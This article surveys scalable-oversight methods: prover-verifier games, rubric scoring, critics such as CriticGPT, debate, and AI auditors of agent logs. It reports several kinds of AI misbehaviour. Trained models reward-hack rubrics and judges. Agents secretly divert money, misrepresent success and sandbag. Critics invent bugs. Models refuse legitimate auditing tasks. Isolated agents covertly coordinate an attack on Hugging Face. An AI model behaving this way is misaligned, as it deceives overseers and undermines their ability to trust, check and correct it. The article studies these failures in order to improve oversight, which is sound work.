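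The next verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including wrong ones that fooled previous verifiers, so it becomes harder to fool. The helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak checker can tell apart from convincing wrong ones. Real models only approach the ideal outcome, in which every helpful solution is correct and the verifier accepts it (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a comparable model could produce (soundness). The verifier would then have a false alarm rate of zero and a catch rate of 100%.

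The method also worked for people, to some extent. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and more of them were correct. The contractors got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

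The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train a solver only to be correct, then leave it unchanged and train a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check, so the solver no longer has to give up accuracy for clarity. However, the second model must preserve the solver's mistakes. If it makes a faulty step look plausible, the rater loses the evidence of the error.

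Both approaches are harder to apply to research reports, because the original game needs a supply of known answers and planted errors could provide only some of them.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lets an expert do part of the judging in advance. The expert writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight, and another person or an AI rater then decides only whether an answer meets each one. HealthBench (2025), a prominent example, contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria written by physicians.

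*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way to combine the verdicts:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of all positive weights

Criteria that describe something undesirable have negative weights, and scores below 0 count as 0. The weakness is that easy criteria can make up for an important one. Suppose an expert writes this rubric for research reports:

| Criterion | Weight | Polished report with the false causal claim | Plain, accurate report |
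|---|---|---|---|
| States the main findings | 4 | Met | Met |
| Separates correlation from cause | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Discusses limitations | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Cites at least ten studies | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Includes a table of results | 2 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | **16** | **75%** | **50%** |

The misleading report scores much higher. An expert who foresaw the problem could add an eight-point penalty for claiming a cause without evidence, which would cut that report's score to 25%. The expert could also group criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets all of them.

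Even a careful rubric can fail once a model trains on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score well on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. One AI rater awarded points during training, and a panel of three stronger AI raters checked them separately. With a weak training rater, the share of newly earned credit that all three panel raters rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. With a stronger training rater, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising.

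Both raters made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. A criterion such as "gives the sample size and explains why it limits the conclusion" makes the first mistake more likely. Splitting it into two criteria makes it easier to apply.

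Better raters solved only part of the problem, because the model also exploited what the rubrics left out. After the model was trained with the stronger rater, the panel preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

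Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench, the figures are 76% and 22.5%. Experts can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could be wrong. A rubric that rewards coverage might therefore encourage a system to write reports with 60 claims instead of 40. If 5% of the claims are false, the longer report contains three false claims instead of two.

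This explanation rests on correlations, and each setup had only one training run. The preferences also came from AI raters, although these agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts usually agree with each other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) supports the general finding. It tracked quality with a measure not used in training and concluded that models exploit rubric rewards in practice.

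One proposal is to score answers on a different random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model can't settle on a template that satisfies a fixed list. This doesn't help with a flaw in an answer that no criterion covers, since every selection will leave it out. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the model's answers. Both could add a missing criterion, but only if something in the process exposes the flaw.

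### When a model chooses the parts

Experts write rubrics for particular questions, but a developer with thousands of different tasks may want a model to split them into parts. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method they call subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

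The researchers tried this on 122 questions where the model had low confidence in its overall answer. The human scores below are majority votes without assistance:

| Dataset | People alone | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| QuALITY | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench | 28.3% | 26.1% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 50% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
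| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 57% | 0% | – |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage) | 17% | 0% | – |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 100% | 0% | – |

Delegation did well on FACTS Search, where many questions require a chain of separate lookups. The model passed nearly half of these subtasks to people, who could search for each missing fact. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting up the questions gave people a starting point on obscure ones, such as one about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata. The gain on each dataset was only about two questions.

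People probably contributed almost nothing to the improvement on QuALITY, since they received only 0.5% of the subtasks and the final score was the same as the model's own. Across all 122 questions, individual answers were no more accurate with delegation (about 26% right) than without it (about 28%).

Most GPQA Diamond questions required experts to weigh several constraints together, but the subtasks separated those constraints. Sometimes the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, without triggering a request for help, and still got the final answer wrong. The drop from 50% may be somewhat exaggerated, because the correct option always came first in this dataset and people chose the first option unusually often.

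A more basic problem is that the subtasks can leave out the question being judged. In the deception datasets, people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but in two cases none of GPT-5-mini's subtasks addressed this. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening, and all ten subtasks were about gardening, including weeds and how to keep cats away. In the other, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheets and payments. Each deception dataset supplied at most ten items, so the exact scores mean little, but failure on every item is consistent with this explanation.

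GPT-5-mini had no stake in the outcome because it was not the system being checked. A system that lists its own claims for checking might learn to leave some out. If the 40-claim report's list omits the false causal claim, the chance of finding a false claim falls from 91% to 70%. If it omits both false claims, the chance falls to zero, however careful the rater is. Training could encourage such omissions because reports score higher when their weak claims go unchecked.

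A fixed rule, such as checking every sentence, prevents this but can still break up a passage's meaning, as the *Pride and Prejudice* example shows. A developer can also have a different model make the list, and ask raters to search a random sample of pages for claims missing from it. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of judgement the task requires, so that it writes subtasks about the assistant's behaviour rather than the topic of conversation. They also suggest using at most five or six subtasks and always including the step that decides the answer. For deception, they propose showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

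A research report likewise needs some questions about the whole, such as whether the conclusion follows from the claims and whether important studies are missing. If the rater who notices problems 30% of the time also reads the whole report, the chance of finding at least one of the two false claims rises only from 91% to about 94%. But if all 40 claims were true and the report had left out a major contrary study, only that rater could notice the omission.

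## Tools that show raters evidence, criticism or opposing arguments

When a report is split into claims, the rater knows what to check but still has to find the evidence and spot errors. Rater assistance means having AI tools do part of this work before the rater decides. A tool can attach a quotation from the source to each claim, write a criticism of the report, or argue one side of a question while another model argues the other. These tools help only if the rater finds their output easier to judge than the report itself.

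### Answers with quotations attached

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model issued written commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The software saved each quoted passage with its page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the saved passages. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each shown with its passages, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

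The quotations were included so that raters could judge whether the sources supported an answer without doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues considered it hard to assess an answer's accuracy without references, because even a rater with a search engine often needs expertise. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answer to one written by a person using the same browser. But about a quarter of the model's answers were false on a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions.

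A model can also invent a quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that removes this risk. The model marks each quotation in a special format, and a program confirms that the same words appear in the source. Raters judge only whether the quotation supports the answer.

Suppose every claim in the 40-claim report comes with a quotation, and a rater needs one minute to compare the two. Checking the whole report would take 40 minutes instead of three hours and twenty minutes. The rater would probably notice the misstated figure, because a genuine quotation about it contains the right number. The false causal claim is harder to catch, because it might come with a genuine sentence from the study's abstract, such as "the treatment reduced symptoms", while the methods section shows that the researchers never assigned the treatment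 at random.

GopherCite's program would pass that quotation because it matches the source word for word. Training could make such cases more common. If raters reward quotations that seem to support the answer, the model learns to pick the most favourable sentence in a source, whether or not it is representative. Showing the surrounding paragraph helps a little, but here the decisive passage is several pages away. The rater needs something that looks for evidence against the claim.

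### Models that write criticism

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in an output and describes them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built an early one at OpenAI by training a model to imitate human-written criticisms. It criticized summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

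Raters with the critic's help found about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. For every ten flaws that unassisted raters found, assisted raters reported about 15, of which about ten came directly from the critic and five were their own. Assisted raters found only about half as many flaws themselves, perhaps because the critiques already covered the obvious ones or because they looked less hard.

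Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising their own work. They found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to recognise flawed answers. A critic may therefore detect a flaw that it doesn't mention, so raters shouldn't treat a lack of criticism as proof that an output is sound.

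### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT on real programming tasks from ChatGPT's training data. Imitating human criticisms would have limited it to roughly what people already noticed, so they used reinforcement learning from human feedback instead:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, plants a subtle bug in it, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
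2. The same contractor compares four criticisms of the altered program, three written by models and one based on their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it catches the planted bug, whether it invents problems and how helpful it is overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. The critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, writes criticisms and adjusts to earn higher scores from the reward model.
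5. When someone uses the critic, a search procedure generates 28 candidate criticisms and picks one.

In one planted bug, a program was supposed to create several separate empty lists, but the contractor changed it to create several references to a single list. The output looks the same at first, but an item added to one list appears in all of them.

Planting a bug makes the second step much easier, because the contractor knows what a good criticism has to mention. Many of ChatGPT's ordinary answers contain no serious bug, and contractors can struggle to tell whether an obscure criticism of such an answer is valid. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, even on bugs ChatGPT made by itself.

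The search in the last step deals with a trade-off. A criticism that lists many problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include invented ones. The search ranks candidates by

score = reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

where the developer chooses m. Suppose one candidate criticises two passages and gets 1.0 from the reward model, and another criticises five passages and gets 0.4. With m = 0.1, the shorter one wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With m = 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training labels. Finding out would have meant running a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

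### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT asked to review code both caught many more planted bugs than OpenAI's experienced contractors. When contractors compared criticisms of the code with planted bugs without knowing who had written them, they preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80% of the time.

The result for natural bugs is less clear. The abstract of the paper by McAleese and colleagues reports a 63% preference for model-written criticisms over human ones. But OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports the same figure as a preference for CriticGPT's criticisms over ChatGPT's. One of these descriptions is probably wrong, so the figure is weak evidence that CriticGPT beat people on natural bugs. An earlier rater had also already noticed these bugs, so the test left out the bugs that people miss.

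In another experiment, researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without criticisms, they found such a problem only 6% of the time.

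The comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have lowered their ratings because a criticism was persuasive rather than right. Still, the critic led reviewers to change their minds about a good number of answers that other people had approved for use in training.

The critic's main weakness was that it invented bugs and complained about trivial details far more often than people did. To combine its thoroughness with people's accuracy, the researchers gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, though still more than people working without it. According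 to OpenAI, other contractors preferred these assisted reviews to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

Suppose a critic reviews the 40-claim report and flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. On average, it flags 1.6 false claims and 3.8 true ones. A rater who checks only those claims needs about 27 minutes and spends most of that time on problems the critic invented. If the rater recognises 70% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, they find an average of 1.1 of the report's two false claims and wrongly reject 0.2 true ones. Without the critic, the rater could check only five or six randomly chosen claims in that time and would find 0.2 false ones on average.

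But suppose the critic's explanations convince the rater to accept half of its wrong flags. The rater then rejects 1.9 true claims, more than the number of false claims they find. This is over-reliance, in which a rater accepts a tool's wrong verdict in cases they would have judged correctly alone. OpenAI reports that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes this way after reading about invented bugs.

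McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether better criticism leads to a better model. They assumed it would, but warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. The programs in their study were short, and each of the critic's comments pointed to a particular passage. Comments like these don't suit flaws in a research report's overall reasoning.

### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

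In 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to bring critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a successor with a different job, reviewing code changes. They write that the earlier research was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer, trained as part of OpenAI's coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, can read the whole codebase that a change affects and run programs to check suspected problems. Giving the GPT-5 model this access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

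OpenAI chose to have the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that bothers them too often. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a comment as

value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take ten hours to fix, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. A style comment that saves 4 minutes is never worth showing, even if it is right, because checking it takes 5.

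The best setting therefore depends on the job. Trębacz and colleagues say that automated checks used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if this means more false alarms. A developer who hires raters to find rare but serious errors in research reports might also want a critic that flags more possible errors than a programmer would tolerate.

By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, it checked every change, and programmers altered their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, though programmers may make a harmless change just to resolve a comment. The team also warns that people could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

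The reviewer is arguably a partial exception to the claim in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no leading company has documented using scalable oversight in production. But it helps programmers decide whether to accept a change, and OpenAI has not published evidence that it improves paid raters' labels. The same paper reports no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

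### Debate and the single adviser

A rater who uses a critic sees objections to an output but may not see the replies to them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges. The method works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. If one model defends the causal claim in the 40-claim report, its opponent can quote the methods section, and the judge only has to decide whether that passage undermines the claim.

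Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They tell the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50%.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debate and consultancy with human judges, who answered questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters and advisers, hired from New York University's debate team, could read the stories. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael adds that the judges' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent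 can point the judge back to that evidence.

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*, their human judges were 88% accurate with debate, compared with a baseline of 60%. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed with a single adviser more often when the adviser was a stronger model. This made the judges less accurate, because half of the advisers were defending wrong answers.

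These results were encouraging, but the judges had no access to the stories, whereas raters of a research report can usually open its sources if they have time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters quoting the right passage. The 2023 study acknowledges that two models could also produce arguments too complicated for the judge to follow.

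The judges in that study also started without strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 or climate change. Longterm Wiki reports that debate improved accuracy by 4–10% compared with a single adviser.

### Supervising a model that is usually right

Real models choose which answer to argue for, rather than deliberately defending the wrong one half the time. They are often right, so a rater can do fairly well by always agreeing with them. Even if a tool makes raters more accurate than an adviser who is wrong half the time, they might still do worse than if they had trusted a real model.

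Recchia and colleagues tested this in a follow-up to Bowman and colleagues' experiment, with 192 participants recruited online. Each participant got four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered each question, discussed it with an AI model and then answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, like the opening statements of a debate. The model had answered three of the four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

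Participants scored 55% before the discussion and 71% after it, still below the model's own 75%. When the model's answer was wrong, they answered correctly 72 times out of 192. As raters of the model's answers, they would therefore have caught 38% of its errors and, given their overall score of 71%, rejected about 18% of its right answers. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake, so at these rates people would improve on the model only if it was right less than about 68% of the time.

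Participants who saw both arguments did better when the model was wrong, and they shifted less towards its answer. The average shift would have taken someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to about 74%, compared with 83% for those who hadn't seen the arguments. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Seeing the opposing argument seems to have made people more willing to disagree with the model. The researchers had not planned the test of cases where the model was wrong, so that result needs repeating.

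In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and more time. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their confidence, saw GPT-4's answer, stated their confidence again, spent about 20 minutes on online research and then gave a final verdict. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

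Each person did about 16 hours of research, yet final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. The model's own answers were 75% accurate. Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant who found nothing that contradicted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

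Raters who research an answer and find nothing against it can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of its wrong answers without casting doubt on any right ones. Such a rater should be 81% confident in the answer. But a rater who mistakenly believes the research would expose 80% of wrong answers will be 94% confident. Practice on planted errors could show raters how many errors their searches miss.

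The list probably didn't help because most of its suggested questions were poor. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed the lists for the 12 test questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants may also have worked through the list mechanically. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple tools, on two-choice questions, with non-experts, and that a debate over several rounds might do better. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that chose its own side.

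### Human debate experiments in 2026

The largest recent experiment doesn't fill that gap, because it still assigns a side to the single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgements from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had constrained an existing market or focused on exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

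In the basic version, each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns of at most 100 words each. They wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other within a round. The researchers produced each debate in both orders. In other versions, participants answered a new question on the same topic after the debate, discussed it with each other, or questioned a single adviser.

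| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. A developer who wants several opinions on a debate would therefore do better to collect separate votes than to have the voters discuss it.

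The title overstates the result. The debate percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 at first and 53 at the end. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, while the single-adviser group started slightly above it, so random guessing on the final answer would also have raised the debate group's accuracy, to about 50%. The margin of error on the final 57.6% is about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% with a single adviser. The study gives some evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but judges with this accuracy would produce very noisy labels.

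Confidence was a useful guide to which judgements to keep. Participants who judged a debate alone or before a discussion were 61.3% accurate. Those who were at least 85% confident were 75% accurate, but they made up only 27.6% of the sample, so the developer would need another way to judge the rest.

Experiments with AI judges are cheaper than those with human judges, so researchers can test more variations. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve coding and logic problems, a second model (the critic) agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic made judges more accurate in three of five combinations of models, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit with less computation.

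In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once judges had the critic's opinion, they also checked the solutions less often and summarised that opinion instead. Human raters might do the same with a confident critic. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Five combinations of models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can measure whether a critic outperforms its raters before paying for the critic.

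A critic may also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic was trained alongside it, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The critic raised the model's best accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but accuracy then held up with further training instead of declining. No one has yet shown the same effect with human judges, whose time would make such an experiment far more expensive.

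### What to put on the rater's screen

In early runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of criticisms. The critic wrote longer and longer arguments and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, although it sometimes left too little room to explain a criticism. Human raters also favour length, up to a point, so a tool for them probably needs a similar limit. Raters could open a longer explanation when they need one.

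hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) gives more practical advice, based on experience rather than experiments. It recommends showing an output as its users would see it, so that an email looks like an email, and hiding details until the rater expands them. It also suggests keyboard shortcuts and a progress counter to reduce wasted effort, showing likely problems first, and adding features only when they are worth the extra complexity. McAleese and colleagues offer some support for showing likely problems first, since they found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they started with the criticisms that their reward model scored highest.

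For the 40-claim report, the screen could show each claim beside its quotation, with the surrounding paragraph and a link to the full source. A critic's comment below could point to the evidence against the claim. The rater should be able to read that evidence before seeing an overall score, because experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that knowing the model's answer affects how people interpret what they find. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that, in scientific reviewing, the person who writes a criticism should not be the only one who turns it into a recommendation to accept or reject.

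Pre-filled forms save time, but they make agreement the easiest choice. To make agreement less automatic, the developer can ask the rater to accept or reject each comment separately. If the rater also records a verdict before seeing the tool's comments, the developer can count how often the comments change a right verdict to a wrong one. Recording these first verdicts for all 40 claims would use up most of the time saved, so a sample is more realistic.

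The sample should include claims that the critic did not flag. Otherwise a rater who trusts the tool will never look at the errors it missed, and the developer can't know how many there are.

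## Testing the tools for faults and for exploitation

Developers need to know how often a critic is right before they show its comments to raters. If they will also train a system on the critic's verdicts, they need to know whether those verdicts stay reliable during training. A faulty tool misses flaws, reports flaws that don't exist, or receives only part of what it judges. CriticGPT, for example, reported nonexistent bugs, and the reward models in the disputed story experiment never received the stories. An exploited tool may have worked well at first, but the system has since learned to produce outputs that the tool scores higher even though they are no better.

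A developer can measure a fault and allow for it, as long as the outputs stay much the same. Exploitation is harder to notice because it raises the tool's scores, just as real improvement does.

### How training finds what a tool misses

A system can exploit a tool without understanding it or intending to, because training on the tool's verdicts makes any output that passes more common, including flawed ones.

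Suppose 50% of a system's outputs are sound, 49% have ordinary flaws and 1% have a flaw the tool cannot detect. The tool approves 90% of the sound outputs, 10% of those with ordinary flaws and all of those with the undetectable flaw. If each round of training changes each kind's share of the outputs in proportion to its approval rate, the mix changes as follows.

| Rounds of training | Sound | Ordinary flaws | Undetectable flaw | Approved by the tool |
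|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% |
| 3 | 97% | Under 1% | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 0% | 14% | 91% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 98% |

Training works well for three rounds because it removes the flaws that the tool can catch. After that, it favours outputs with the undetectable flaw, mainly because the tool never rejects them but wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs. Quality then collapses while approval keeps rising. If the tool approved every sound output, about 98% of outputs would end up sound and stay that way. A false alarm rate that only annoys raters can therefore do real damage in training. Developers usually penalise large changes in behaviour, which slows this process.

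*Steering RL Training* shows how quickly a real system can learn to exploit its reward. A small model, Qwen3-4B, received rewards for solving programming problems, but it could also earn them without solving the problems. In every observed run, it learned to earn them this way within about 100 training steps. It then did so 79% of the time in evaluation.

Testing a tool with planted errors won't necessarily reveal exploitation. After 50 rounds, the tool in the table still catches 90% of ordinary flaws, so its score on a test made of ordinary flaws wouldn't drop, even though four in five outputs are now bad. The developer also needs gold labels for outputs that the trained system produced.

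### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 research reports are seriously flawed. A critic flags 19 of them, a catch rate of 95%. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound reports, a false alarm rate of 10%. The share of its flags that are real is

19 / (19 + 98) ≈ 16%

Catching more of the flawed reports would hardly help. If the critic caught all 20, 17% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 2%.

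In a test with 20 flawed reports and 20 sound ones, the same critic raises 19 correct flags and two false ones, so 90% of its flags are real. Because this share depends on the mix of reports, a developer should measure the two error rates in the test and then recalculate the share for the mix that raters will see.

The critic is still useful. Experts need 390 hours to fully recheck the 117 flagged reports, compared with 3,333 hours for all 1,000, and only one of the 883 accepted reports is flawed. But a rater who sees five false alarms for every real problem may start to dismiss flags without reading them.

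A 2% rate of serious flaws is plausible. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent said it had finished converting a set of tests when it hadn't. When flaws are rarer, a smaller share of the flags reviewers raise are correct. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, calculate that if 1% of research projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the projects their human auditors flagged would actually be sabotaged.

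### AI auditors that read agents' logs

AI agents leave logs of their actions, and often their reasoning, that are far too long for people to read in full, so developers increasingly have other models read them. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes 10,919 logs that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, collected to test such auditors. People reviewed 2,690 of them, looking mainly for reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). When METR allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the best AI auditors caught 80–90% of the misbehaviour.

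*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. At these rates, if 2% of logs contained misbehaviour, only 25–30% of flags would be correct.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing. Hall and Thompson kept METR's original prompt to keep the results comparable, and they suspect that a different prompt would have worked. A refusal is easy to handle when someone notices it, but if the developer's software records it as "no problem found", the tool will miss every flaw in that log.

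The 80% figure may also be too high for subtler behaviour. METR found no natural sandbagging beyond a few cases of models giving up early, so it instructed a model to sabotage tasks and then edited mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. It warns that many of the resulting cases are obvious. Auditors also needed to see the model's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but seeing it made little difference for reward hacking.

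Other auditors have raised false alarms more often. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor caught 81.5% of unsafe logs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A version that the researchers had not yet tuned ran fewer audits and used 29% fewer tokens, but it caught only 37% of the unsafe logs and raised slightly more false alarms. A tool should therefore be tested again after any change made to reduce its computation.

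Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors don't seem good enough where a developer must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that a developer who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example with 1,000 reports, the critic flags 11.7%, so the estimate is (0.117 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 2%, which is correct. The developer still doesn't know which reports are flawed. When flaws are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can also distort the estimate. If the developer believes the rate is 9% when it is really 10%, the estimate rises to 3.1%.

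### METR's reliance on AI analysts

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of investigating the incident with AI tools.

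Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to spot-check it, but both the analysis and the logs were hard to interpret, so they often had to rely on the agents' claims without verifying them.

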